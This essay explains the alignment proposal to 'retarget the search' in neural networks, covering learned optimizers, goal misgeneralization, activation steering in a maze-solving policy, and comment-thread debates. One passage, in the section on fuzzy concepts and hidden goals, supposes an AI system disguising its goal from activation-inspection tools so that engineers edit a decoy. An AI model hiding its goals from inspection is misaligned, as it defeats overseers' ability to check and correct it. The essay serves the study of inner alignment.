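# Retargeting the search and steerable goal representations in maze-solving agents

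## What would it mean for a network to hold a goal that can be swapped?

Retargeting the search is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, suggested in 2022 that a capable neural network may contain a general process for finding plans, and that engineers who located this process could point it at a different goal without retraining the network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) changed a single number inside a network that guides a mouse through mazes, and the mouse often went to a new place, though not to every place they chose.

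One description of that result is that the network had a goal and the experimenters swapped it. This may be right, but it combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

### Policies, weights and activations

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable coefficients, called weights. It passes a list of numbers through a series of layers and outputs another list. In a policy network, the input is an observation of an environment and the output is a probability for each action the agent can take. The maze network takes in a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture of the maze and outputs probabilities for five actions: up, right, down, left and do nothing. The agent takes one of these actions, and the network then repeats the process with the new picture.

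Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding good policies by trial and reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a loop: the policy picks an action, the environment sends back an observation, and the agent uses the observation in picking its next action. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and training looks for a policy π that makes the expected total as large as possible:

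V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s₀ is the starting situation, s_t and a_t are the situation and the action at step t, and E is the average over everything that might happen while the policy is acting. The formula doesn't imply that the network contains the reward function, which is part of the training program. That program uses the reward scores to adjust the weights, and once training stops the network runs without the reward function. Murphy's diagram of an agent does include an internal goal, which the agent compares with its own state, and engineers can build agents that way. But the maze network came out of training with no part labelled "goal", so finding out whether it has one requires examining the network.

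Training fixes a network's weights, but its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, change with each input. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, a small filter slides across a grid of numbers and computes the same weighted sum at each position. The results form a new grid, called a channel, laid out roughly like the picture, so a high activation in the top left of a channel tends to reflect something in the top left of the maze. The maze network has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights. Roughly halfway through, it has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers for each picture.

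To make an activation edit, an experimenter pauses the computation at some layer, overwrites one or more activations, and lets the later layers continue from the new values. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering, its term for editing activations to influence behaviour, with the more familiar methods of fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting changes the input, while steering changes neither. The edit is also easy to undo, so an experimenter can run the same network on the same picture with and without it and attribute any difference in behaviour to the edit. Such a difference shows that the later layers use the edited activations, but not what those activations represent.

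### Optimizers and heuristics

In this literature, search means going through candidate moves, routes or whole plans, scoring them against some standard and keeping one that scores well. A mouse can get out of a maze by search or by following a heuristic, which is a rule that leads straight from a situation to an action, such as "keep to the left-hand wall".

The distinction matters because *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by how it works internally, not by how good its results are. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the optimizing.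 Most trained networks might be like the bottle cap, but training could also produce a network that runs its own search, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer (a learned optimizer).

A learned optimizer involves two objectives. The training process uses one to select weights, and the network's own search uses the other to select actions. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the programmers want, and inner alignment means that the network's objective matches the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Training would reward an agent that seeks red things as much as one that seeks doors. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the first agent would go to the red objects and the second to the doors.

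In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, and it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent in a new setting competently pursues something other than what training was meant to reward. Their formal definition depends on whether some reward function predicts the agent's path better than the hypothesis that the agent is a "device", a fixed policy that isn't aiming at anything. The definition doesn't refer to the network's internals, so researchers can establish goal misgeneralization without knowing whether a wrong goal is stored anywhere.

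Behaviour can fail to reveal an agent's goal in other ways too. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent that keeps failing at a task may have the goal but lack the skill, and that an agent with the wrong goal may behave well during testing because doing so serves that goal. For reasons like these, they and many other researchers also examine activations.

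### The stored-goal picture

The philosopher Carlsmith's *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness* gives the nearest thing to a standard account of a swappable goal. People who discuss the goals of AI systems, Carlsmith observes, tend to imagine a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-pursuing engine", which consists of the system's knowledge, planning and other abilities. If the goal in the slot changes, the engine pursues the new one. Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness and contrasts it with a messy kind, which grows out of many local heuristics and impulses and has no sharp line between goals, beliefs and skills. The difference is one of degree, with humans probably somewhere in the middle, and Carlsmith considers it very much an open question where neural networks fall.

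The slot-and-engine idea, or stored-goal picture, is still too loose to test. It can be split into five claims:

1. One can locate the goal: some identifiable set of numbers in the network specifies what the agent is after.
2. The goal is distinct from the agent's beliefs and skills, so that a change to it leaves those as they were.
3. The agent's behaviour depends on it.
4. The agent competently pursues any target that an experimenter writes in the same format.
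5. All of this holds across situations, including ones unlike those in training.

Distinctness and competence have a long history in psychology. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) say that goals, unlike habits, control behaviour rationally and combine flexibly with whatever the agent knows. The classic test is to change the outcome and see whether behaviour changes too. For example, an experimenter moves the water in a maze, and if the rat stops going to the old spot after very little retraining, psychologists take that as evidence of a goal rather than a habit. If goals do combine with knowledge in this way, an agent given a new goal should be able to use its old knowledge to pursue it sensibly, which is the competence claim.

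A network can carry the same information twice, so its behaviour may depend on a goal even if deleting one copy of that goal changes nothing. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a language model as it wrote programs made of several sub-tasks. They found 122 attention heads (components that bring information from earlier text to the current position) whose output specifies the next sub-task. The model could keep working with just these 122 when the researchers cut off nearly all the other heads in the upper layers from the task description. But it also kept working when they cut off only the 122, and performance fell sharply only once they cut off a wider set of 250.

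Sen Sharma and colleagues have their own criteria for a goal: the agent commits to it before acting, can achieve it by different means in different surroundings, and keeps it active until the task is done. None of the five claims covers the last criterion. I think that omission is harmless for the maze network, which has no memory and computes every action from the current picture alone, so anyone who edits the network must repeat the edit at every step. The language model may work similarly. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it repeatedly reads its goal from the prompt instead of carrying it forward, in which case the lasting copy of the goal is in the input.

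Some philosophers doubt that an agent's goal need be represented inside it. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Cheese is its goal partly because of its surroundings. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and used another network to predict from the weights which task each had learned. It did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. But the experiment shows only that the classifiers they tried found no code common to all those networks, and swapping a goal requires only a code that works within one network. The mouse is a stronger objection because it raises doubt about whether the same swap would work across situations. Replacing "yellow" with "blue" in the mouse's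 head would change its goal in a world where the things worth seeking differ in colour, but perhaps in no other.

### Three agents in a corridor

A toy case makes the differences between the claims easier to see. A corridor has eight squares, numbered from left to right. The reward and a visible marker are always on square 8, and an episode ends when the agent gets there. Agent A always steps right. Agent B stores a single number in a register and steps toward the square with that number; training has set the number to 8. Agent C goes to the marker if it detects one within two squares, and otherwise steps right. All three take the same route to the reward from every starting square.

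If we write "3" into B's register, B walks to square 3 and stops, taking two steps right from square 1 or three steps left from square 6. Any number from 1 to 8 works equally well from any starting square, and B's way of moving stays the same. All five claims are true of B within this corridor.

A goal that someone can swap may still be the wrong goal. If someone moves the real reward and its marker to square 3 but leaves the register alone, B will walk from square 5 to square 8. B only compares two numbers and doesn't search. Another version of B could list possible routes and pick one that ends on the stored number, which would make it an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. The two versions behave identically in an open corridor. In a maze, the way to a square often begins by leading away from it, so only the version that searches can reliably get there. Wentworth's proposal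 needs the search as well as the stored target.

C has no register, but it has some internal signal that indicates markers, and an experimenter can use it to fake a marker at square 3. If C is on square 1, the fake marker is two squares away, and C goes to it and stops. If C is on square 6, the fake marker is three squares away and has no effect; the real marker on square 8 is within range, so C goes there as usual. C's behaviour from square 1 depends on the signal, but the signal is closer to a belief ("there is a marker on 3") than to a goal, because C's disposition to approach nearby markers is in its rule, which the edit didn't change.

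Real agents can show this kind of pull. Arghal and colleagues had a language model move through small grids to a goal square, and in some grids they left a key that opened nothing. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its steps that weren't on a best route were toward the key. The agent's behaviour resembles C's, but the mechanism may be quite different.

A has no goal representation to edit, since it holds no number and detects no marker. It stops at square 8 only because the corridor ends there. An experimenter could overwrite its output, turning every "right" into "left", and A would then go to square 1. But to make A stop on square 3, the experimenter would have to watch where A was and switch the override at the right moment, so the goal would be in the experimenter, not in A. The CoinRun agent looks much like A. In further tests, Langosco and colleagues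 found that "move right" explained its behaviour better than "move to the wall at the end".

No behavioural test within the eight squares can distinguish A from an unedited B. A twelve-square corridor would distinguish them, because A would walk to square 12 and B would stop at square 8.

B and C are easy to confuse. With the fake marker on square 3, C always goes there from squares 1 to 5 and never from 6 or 7. An experimenter who averaged over the seven starting squares would report that the edit works about 71% of the time, which would hide this split. An experimenter who always started C on square 1 and tried fake markers on squares 2, 3, 4 and 5 would succeed every time, because C is already walking right and comes within range of each marker. These results would be the same as B's. Starting the agent on square 6 with the fake marker on square 3 would reveal the difference.

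## What does the proposal to retarget the search say?

Wentworth proposed retargeting the search of a far more capable system, much as an experimenter can retarget agent B by changing its register. The target could be any concept the system has, including "what the user intends". The proposal appeared in a 2022 blog post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search".

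Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a network represent and how the network uses them. Wentworth starts the post by complaining that people who propose complicated schemes for aligning AI tend to add that their scheme would work better with good interpretability tools. If the tools were that good, he argues, developers could use them to align the system directly and drop the scheme.

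### Two assumptions and three steps

The first assumption is some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different minds end up with roughly the same concepts if they learn from the same environment. In *The Plan* (2025), one of his yearly posts on his research, Wentworth illustrates the idea with gas in a box. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their velocities, so after a short time the only information that still helps to predict the gas is its energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. That is as true for a superintelligence as for a human, so both have reason to think in terms of those quantities. The alignment proposal needs the hypothesis to hold for much less tidy concepts. The system must have a concept of human values, of what the user intends, of how a human would act, or of corrigibility, which is roughly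 a willingness to let people correct it.

The second assumption is that training produces a general-purpose search, a process that takes any of a broad range of goals and returns a plan for achieving it. Wentworth relies on Hubinger and colleagues' argument that training can produce a learned optimizer. But the proposal also requires that the search accept different goals, and a learned optimizer could have its objective built into every part of its search, leaving no separate goal to swap.

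Given both assumptions, Wentworth's method has three steps:

1. Find the concept inside the network that corresponds to the chosen target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it pursues that concept.

Retargeting is meant to fix agents like the red-seeking maze agent that Hubinger and colleagues imagined. Suppose the agent plans its routes by search and has concepts of both doors and red. Engineers would find both concepts, disconnect the search from "red" and connect it to "door", and the agent would then go to blue doors too. They wouldn't have to retrain it or guess which objective new training would favour. This is why Wentworth claims the method "completely and totally" eliminates the inner alignment problem.

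Retargeting the search doesn't solve outer alignment, the problem of specifying the right goal. If the programmers wanted the agent to find a way out of the building, a search aimed at doors would also take it to cupboards. Wentworth considers it an advantage that this problem remains visible, because he thinks other schemes tend to move the hard part of alignment around without removing any of it. He recommends retargeting as a simple baseline with obvious ways to fail.

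"Eliminates" is a strong word, because engineers who connect the search to a concept that only resembles "door" will still have an agent with the wrong objective. The method requires them to read and write the network's concepts accurately instead of getting training to instil the right objective, and how much easier that is depends on their tools.

### Writing the target in the network's concepts

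The first step is probably harder than it sounds. Wentworth expects it to be more like writing the target in the AI's "internal concept-language" than picking a concept from a list. A network might have separate concepts for the user, wanting and requests but no single concept for "what the user intends", so engineers would have to combine them to express that target. Only experiments could show which targets are easy to express, but Wentworth guesses that user intention and human mimicry will be easier than human values.

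*The Plan* (2023) explains why Wentworth doesn't think existing editing methods are good enough. One of them, ROME, makes a small change to a language model's weights to alter a single fact, so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example. An engineer could try to write a new target in the same way. But the components that such methods pick out are polysemantic, meaning that each helps represent several unrelated things. Wentworth attributes this to researchers deciding in advance what the units of representation are (single neurons, say, or directions in activation space) when they should be discovering them. Engineers would also need a precise account of the human concept they were matching, and a phrase in English may not provide one.

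Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because aiming one at "not-quite-the-right-target" could be the end of us. It matters what kind of error this is. Let U(x) be how good an outcome x really is, and V(x) the score that the target inside the network gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than some small amount ε. If x* is the outcome that is really best, and y is the outcome the search picks because it has the highest V, then

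U(y) ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ V(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε

The search therefore loses at most 2ε compared with the best outcome, a bound that Wentworth states in the 2023 post. A target that is slightly wrong everywhere does little harm, but one that is nearly right in familiar situations and badly wrong in some unfamiliar ones is dangerous, because a powerful search will go wherever the score is highest. Wentworth's example is the Soviet nail factory that made useless thumbtacks when planners judged it by the number of nails, and big lumps of metal when they switched to judging it by weight.

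Timing is also a problem, because the system might become misaligned before developers make the edit. They would probably have to retarget the search regularly during training, even while it was only partly formed. Further training could also undo an earlier edit, since it keeps adjusting the weights toward whatever earns reward.

Wentworth admits that either assumption could fail and offers some consolation in each case. If networks don't share our concepts, interpretability may be hopeless, but many rival schemes would also work less well. If they don't contain a retargetable search, they may not be very dangerous. The second point holds only if dangerous intelligence requires such a search, which nobody has shown.

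### The outermost call

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, asked Wentworth in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* what sort of system he had in mind. The whole system could be a single search with a fixed objective, or the search could be a subroutine that other parts of the system call to solve one problem after another. Wentworth meant something like the second. Shah had been assuming the first, because a mesa-optimizer is supposed to have an objective of its own, and a subroutine that gets a new target with every call doesn't seem to have one.

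In the subroutine design, some part of the system must choose the targets, and Shah asked whether the plan was to replace that part with a fixed concept. If the system would be just as capable afterwards, why wouldn't training have already done the same thing with a fixed concept of reward?

Wentworth answered that a good search calls itself to solve subproblems. For example, a household robot's search might receive the target "have dinner ready by eight", call itself with the target "get the ingredients", and from there call itself again with "get to the shop". If engineers replaced the target in every call with "do what the user intends", the robot could no longer work out how to get to the shop. They should replace only the target of the "outermost call", the one about dinner, which doesn't serve any larger problem. The search would then set its own subproblems as before.

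Shah agreed that a trained network could have this design and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, although he was unsure where the concepts would be. He still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor part.

The answer identifies which target to replace but leaves open where the current one comes from. If the outermost target is stored in something like agent B's register, engineers can overwrite it once. But the network might compute its target anew in each situation, as the language model that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied may do when it rereads its goal from the prompt. Engineers would then have to override the target every time or rebuild the process that produces it. They might still redirect the network, but they wouldn't have found a stored goal in it.

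Another reader of the post pointed out that a network may also contain searches that aren't for choosing actions. For example, a system might work out where a friend is by considering a café, the cinema and a volunteer camp, then picking the most likely. If engineers mistook this for the planning search and aimed it at the user's wishes, the system would believe the friend was wherever the user wanted them to be. The second step therefore has to distinguish searches for plans from searches for facts. Agent C's fake marker raised a similar difficulty.

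### Fuzzy concepts, hidden goals and weak tools

Training gives a network concepts that are only as precise as its task requires. Suppose that during training, what users ask for is always what benefits them. The network may then have one concept that covers both, and a search aimed at that concept will behave well for a while. When the network later encounters cases where the two differ, its concept splits, and the original edit doesn't determine whether the target becomes "what the user asks for" or "what benefits the user". This is the pointer resolution problem. Engineers couldn't solve it by writing an exact definition, because the edit can only point at concepts the network already has.

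One reply is to include the target in training from the start, for instance through the reward, so that the network has to keep refining the relevant concept as it learns. This might work, but it requires a good specification of the target outside the network, and a poor one could do harm. It would also remove much of the proposal's appeal, which was that engineers could set the objective without relying on training to instil it.

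A commenter on *The Plan* (2025) accepts that natural abstractions exist but makes an exception for concepts that depend on how a particular kind of mind is built. "Love" and "humour" may be natural for humans and much less so for an AI. The way people revise their values as they learn and reflect may also depend on the human mind, so an AI aimed at our present values could still develop them in a direction we wouldn't.

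Deception is a separate worry, because a network with clear concepts could still hide how it uses them. A system trying to preserve its own goal would have reason to disguise it from anyone inspecting its activations. If the system could fool the inspection tools, engineers might edit a decoy and believe they had succeeded. Defenders of the proposal reply that engineers should run the tools almost continuously from the start of training, to catch such a system before it is capable enough to fool them. This would take a lot of computation, but it fits Wentworth's advice to retarget early. Early retargeting might also have a lasting benefit, since a capable system that already had the right target would have reason to protect it.

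Shah's more practical objection is that retargeting needs more precise interpretability tools than debate does. In debate, one of the schemes that Wentworth hoped to replace, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Even if the tools reveal only whether particular neurons are active, one debater can use them to point out that its opponent is thinking about synthesizing pathogens. Retargeting can't use such partial information, because engineers can't safely connect the search to a concept if they know only roughly where the search is or what the concept means. Wentworth agreed that the disagreement depended on this point and on whether networks will contain a retargetable search at all.

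Another commenter suggested that tools that can read a search's target would be useful even if they couldn't replace it. If developers saw the wrong target emerge, they could change the training set-up and start again, perhaps without repeating all of the training. But developers who restart until the tool shows the right target may end up selecting a network whose target the tool reads incorrectly.

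### Byrnes's version for model-based reinforcement learning

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of hypothetical AI systems that learn much as the brain does, argued in the same comments that retargeting doesn't require a search to emerge by itself, because programmers might build one. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent uses a model of the world to consider possible plans and scores them with a learned value function. An engineer could look for a concept in the world model and set its value by hand.

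*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023) works this out with the story of a person whose greatest hero declares that the moon is awesome. The person becomes a moon enthusiast, and every thought with the moon in it becomes more attractive. Byrnes offers a simple model in which the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts. For the thought of hanging up a picture of the moon, this might be

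V(thought) = w₁·v(moon) + w₂·v(poster on the wall) + w₃·v(white circle on black)

where the weights w depend on how the person is thinking about it. Raising v(moon) raises the value of this thought, and of buying moon-themed trading cards or travelling to the moon.

For an AI, the engineers would raise the value of "human flourishing". They could let the system watch videos, record which activations appear when someone says those words, give that pattern a very high value and set the value of everything else to zero. Byrnes describes many ways this could go wrong. For example, the pattern might stand for "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'", so the engineers would need to study when it is active and what it connects to. Corrigibility would be harder to find than flourishing, because they would have to identify when the system is being sincerely helpful, which looks the same from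 the outside as pretending.

Setting the value of everything else to zero could also make the agent incompetent. A real agent probably has to value recharging its battery directly, whereas an all-knowing one would recharge because it could see that this would eventually help people flourish. Byrnes suggests letting the old values fade gradually while the agent learns new ones for whatever serves flourishing, but those new values might eventually compete with flourishing. So even in a system with a separate value function, changing the goal may disturb the agent's skills, which counts against the claim that goals and skills are distinct.

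Byrnes called the plan mediocre from the start, and by *My AGI safety research* (2025) he had come to think that plans of this type have "severe issues" that may not be solvable. His main concern is that the system keeps learning after the engineers give it a desire. As it acquires new concepts and finds new options, it may eventually stop wanting something we like, which is another case of the pointer resolution problem.

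### Could anyone retarget a person?

At the end of 2025, retargeting was still part of Wentworth's median plan. Researchers would first clear up their confusions about agency and abstraction, then look through an AI's concepts for a good target, then retarget the search. He works mostly on abstraction, which he regards as the bottleneck for many other plans too. He says researchers understand much less about how a network represents the structure of its environment than about which physical structures make natural concepts. The first step is therefore still far from an engineering procedure. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a 2025 review of technical AI safety, estimates that the field has between one and ten full-time researchers.

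In the comments on the 2025 update, readers argued over whether a small edit could retarget a human being. One imagined a clever person living on a well-supplied desert island for fifty years, and asked whether a simple change to their brain at the start could make them spend much of that time on one chosen problem in algebraic number theory. Making them work on it for ten minutes seems possible, given enough neuroscience, since people take up arbitrary problems all the time. Over years, though, the person would wonder why they were doing this, or drift toward other questions. An editor couldn't simply remove that tendency, because solving a hard problem requires asking open-ended questions about what to work on next. On this view, a person's values are spread across habits, principles and drives, and no small edit can replace them.

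Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from a thought experiment. If you imagine having a quite different goal, the plans you make for it aren't much worse than the ones you make for yourself. This suggests that the ability to plan is nearly independent of the goal, at least over short periods. An edit that started such a thought experiment and kept it from ending would already redirect a great deal of ability. The first commenter agreed about short periods and, after a few hours' thought, became somewhat more hopeful about long-term retargeting toward well-defined research problems, but still thought it looked "cursed".

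The two commenters disagree least about short periods, which are also the easiest to test. Experiments on the maze network, which has no memory, can show whether an edit redirects the agent while the edit stays in place, but not whether a system that remembers and reflects would keep a new goal after a single edit.

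## Should we expect a trained network to contain a general search?

Engineers can retarget a network's search only if the network has one and the search accepts different goals. Several readers of Wentworth's proposal doubted that training would produce such a search. Some of them were picturing a different kind of search from the one he meant, so he explained his in a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022).

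### Planning without listing plans

The doubters were imagining what Wentworth calls "babble and prune", which means generating candidate plans, throwing out the bad ones, and repeating. This is impractically slow when a plan has many parts. If a plan involves ten choices with ten options each, there are ten billion possible plans. A planner who can settle the choices one at a time has to consider only a hundred options.

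People mostly plan in the second way. Wentworth's example is a trip to the grocery store. Someone with a full calendar and a dozen shops in reach looks for a free hour first, because that rules out the most options, and then chooses a shop near where they'll be then. If they want frozen food, they move the trip to the end of the day, when they're going home anyway. They never compare complete trips, and they leave details like the exact route for later.

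Wentworth therefore defines general-purpose search only by its input and output. It takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. We check whether a search works by looking at the consequences of its plans, but the search itself needn't spend its time evaluating consequences. It doesn't have to solve every possible problem, and it is only one part of general problem-solving, which also requires gathering information, building a model of the world and carrying out plans.

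Leon Lang, a reader, wasn't sure that this gets rid of the babbling. He pointed out that chess players sometimes run through possible moves, and that a program that lists the open shops has to go through a database to find them. Wentworth replied that babbling is fine for a small subproblem, and that most of the work is breaking a big problem into small ones.

### A* in a maze of nine squares

A* is a standard method for finding short routes, and both sides of the dispute use it as an example. For each square it has found a route to, A* estimates the remaining distance to the destination and adds the number of steps from the start. It picks the square with the lowest total, checks that square's neighbours, and repeats until it picks the destination. The estimate is called a heuristic, which here means a guide for the search, not a rule for acting.

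A mouse is in a maze of nine squares, numbered like the keys of a phone, with 1, 2 and 3 in the top row. It starts on 7, in the bottom left, and can move up, down, left or right. The cheese is on 9, in the bottom right, and the only wall is between 8 and 9.

To get the estimates, we ignore the wall and the rule against moving diagonally. The shortest path to the cheese is then a straight line, so we use its length. This is called relaxation. We drop some of the constraints, solve the easier problem, and use the answer as a guide to the full one.

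| Square | Steps from 7 | Straight-line distance to 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.24 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.41 | 3.41 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.83 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.24 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

After the start, A* picks 8, where the wall blocks the way to 9. It then picks 4, 5, 6 and 9, which gives a route of four steps. It never picks 1, 2 or 3, though without the estimates it would have picked 1 and 2. No other route is shorter, because A* estimates each square's distance to the cheese with a straight line, which is never longer than the real route.

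If we move the cheese to 1, A* measures the distances to 1 instead and picks 4, then 1. The same heuristic works for any destination without further learning.

A programmer who knew that the cheese would always be on 9 could improve the search by storing a table of the true distance from every square to 9, taking the wall into account. A* would then pick only squares on a shortest route. But the table wouldn't help A* find a route to any other square. Much of the dispute is over which of these two designs a trained network would resemble.

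### Wentworth's case that heuristics carry over

A search can use relaxation to produce its own heuristics for new goals. Wentworth also argues that heuristics tend to depend on the environment much more than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a decent heuristic for almost any road trip but useless for moderating an online debate. Finding a free hour first is a good heuristic for a busy person planning a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema, but a poor one for somebody with time to spare.

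His explanation is that problems in the same environment share most of their constraints, such as physical laws, human laws and limits on money and time, and that the same few constraints tend to be the tight ones. *Searching for Search* (2022), a post by researchers at the AI company Conjecture, has a similar example: nearly every plan for a long journey includes booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination. A planner can also store solutions to recurring subproblems.

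None of this implies that training would find such a search. To argue that it would, Wentworth starts from an argument by Hubinger and colleagues that training favours compact solutions. If a policy needs fewer of a network's parameters, the rest can vary freely, so more settings of the weights produce that policy and training is more likely to find one. A search can be much more compact than a list of everything it would recommend.

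Wentworth adds that a search with a single goal built in couldn't call itself on subproblems, as the household robot's search does when it moves from making dinner to getting the ingredients. So even a network trained for only one goal would have a use for a search that accepts many goals. This part of his argument bears most directly on retargeting.

Thane Ruthenis commented on the post that Wentworth had left out another reason. Agents in the real world often face situations unlike any that came before, so they couldn't have memorized a response. If failure is fatal, that puts direct pressure on them to be general. Ruthenis saw something similar in machine learning, where developers avoid repeating training examples. Wentworth agreed that this was important and that he had missed it.

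This point supports search better than it supports retargeting, though. A mouse that always wants the bottom-right square but meets new walls every time can't memorize its routes, so it has good reason to search. But it needs to be able to search for other squares only as steps on the way to that one. New situations favor a search that can handle new obstacles, and something else, such as the recursion Wentworth describes, has to explain why that search would also accept new goals.

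### Shah's objection from cost

Rohin Shah gave two reasons for doubt in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. The first was that "networks contain a retargetable search" is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, so he gave it a low probability to begin with. The arguments for it seemed to him too weak to raise that probability much.

The second was the amount of computation required. A network that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't evaluate 10¹⁰⁰ plans and choose the best. It might evaluate ten plans, or a million, but then most of the intelligence is in whatever generates those plans, and changing how the network chooses among them may achieve little. If all ten plans lead to the bottom-right square, changing the target can at most make the network choose the plan that passes nearest to the new target.

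Wentworth was puzzled, since Shah obviously knew about methods like A* that don't list every plan. Shah replied that A* made things worse for the proposal, because engineers would have to change the heuristic as well as the goal, and the heuristics of a very capable system would presumably be far more specialized than any in use today. For example, if engineers change the destination from 9 to 1 but keep the table of distances to 9, A* works through 4, 8, 5, 6 and 9 before it picks 1, which is only two steps from the start. Wentworth answered that relaxation would supply a new heuristic for the new goal.

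Which of them is right depends on which of Shah's two designs the system has. If the network calls a search as a subroutine, some other part may have to choose the subgoals and heuristics, and Shah thought that most of the alignment work would then be in that part. If the whole network is a single search with a fixed objective, it has only one goal, and Shah asked why training wouldn't fill it with shortcuts that work only for that goal.

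Wentworth had the subroutine in mind, and expected its heuristics to be either produced inside the search or drawn from a standard library that serves every goal. Shah conceded that his efficiency argument doesn't clearly apply to a search that calls itself on subproblems. His question about the single search, which is closer to the usual idea of a mesa-optimizer, went unanswered.

### Could Stockfish play for something other than winning?

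Another commenter illustrated the objection with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Stockfish combines a search through possible moves, which would work for many goals, with specialized methods for judging who is likely to win. Suppose we wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible instead. (The commenter's version was to maximize the largest number of pawns you ever have, which is trivial because a player starts with eight and can't gain any.) Stockfish could still search through moves, but its judgements about who is winning would no longer help it choose which ones to explore.

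Course notes from the University of Vermont describe how chess programs make these judgements. The program adds up terms for things like pawn structure, mobility and threats, and much depends on the coefficient it gives each term. Programs may use different formulas for the opening, middle game and endgame, and they can look up some endgame positions in a database. A pawn-keeping program could probably reuse some of the terms, since a threat to a pawn still matters, but it would need new coefficients. It couldn't use the endgame database, because the database records how to win and a winning player will often give up a pawn. Someone would have to compute a new one.

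The commenter thought that finding equally good heuristics for the new goal would take a separate learning process. The same would apply to an AI with a good concept of human values, which might still be bad at judging how its actions affect those values in the long run.

The commenter expected a retargeted system to lose a lot of ability, because specialized methods multiply the speed of a search instead of adding a little to it. The example was sorting. Shuffling ten cards at random until they happen to be in order takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, whereas quicksort, a standard sorting method, needs about 25 comparisons. But quicksort doesn't support this argument well, because a programmer can make it sort by size, date or alphabet, just as fast each time, by changing the rule for comparing two items. It is specialized to one kind of problem but can serve many goals within it,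 as Wentworth says good heuristics can. Stockfish's endgame tables are a better example for the commenter's argument.

Another participant replied that specialized systems like Stockfish aren't the ones to worry about. They argued that large networks with varied training data learn general techniques, and that a system general enough to be dangerous should be general enough to retarget. The commenter answered that a general system's abilities can still be very uneven. Humans are much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go, and they build specialized tools for tasks that don't suit them. An AI may be excellent at building tools that optimize things it can measure without knowing how to build one that optimizes for human values.

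The commenter argued that if retargeting made some systems less capable, they might lose out to systems that nobody had retargeted. The other participant didn't expect much competition, because with good enough interpretability tools, developers could retarget every system that mattered, and these would pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. The commenter thought even moderate competition would be a problem, and compared it to having only an older machine-learning method while rivals have modern deep learning. Neither had a way to measure the loss of capability, but they agreed that a retargeted system would pursue its new goal to some extent.

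### Vendrov on compactness

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov disputed the argument from compactness. Gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error.

The usual measure of a program's compactness is its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that does the same thing. This measure ignores how long the program takes to run. For example, shuffling a list until it is in order is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is also one of the slowest. Human programmers like short programs because their time costs more than the computer's. Vendrov suggests that this is why people expect simple programs to contain searches.

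Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a computation of fixed size, which in Vendrov's illustration has at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. A search would take up some of the computation that the network could have used for a better direct policy. Gradient descent doesn't make up for this by rewarding a short description, so Vendrov expected something more like a diffuse bundle of heuristics. He gave AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft at a very high level, as an example of a system that probably doesn't consider many possibilities before it acts. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, does consider tens of thousands of positions before a move, but its programmers built that search by hand.

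Vendrov allowed for exceptions, including tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving randomly generated mazes. No shortcut would be much more efficient than searching there, so even a slight preference for simplicity could lead to a search. The network that Mini and colleagues edited had to solve such mazes.

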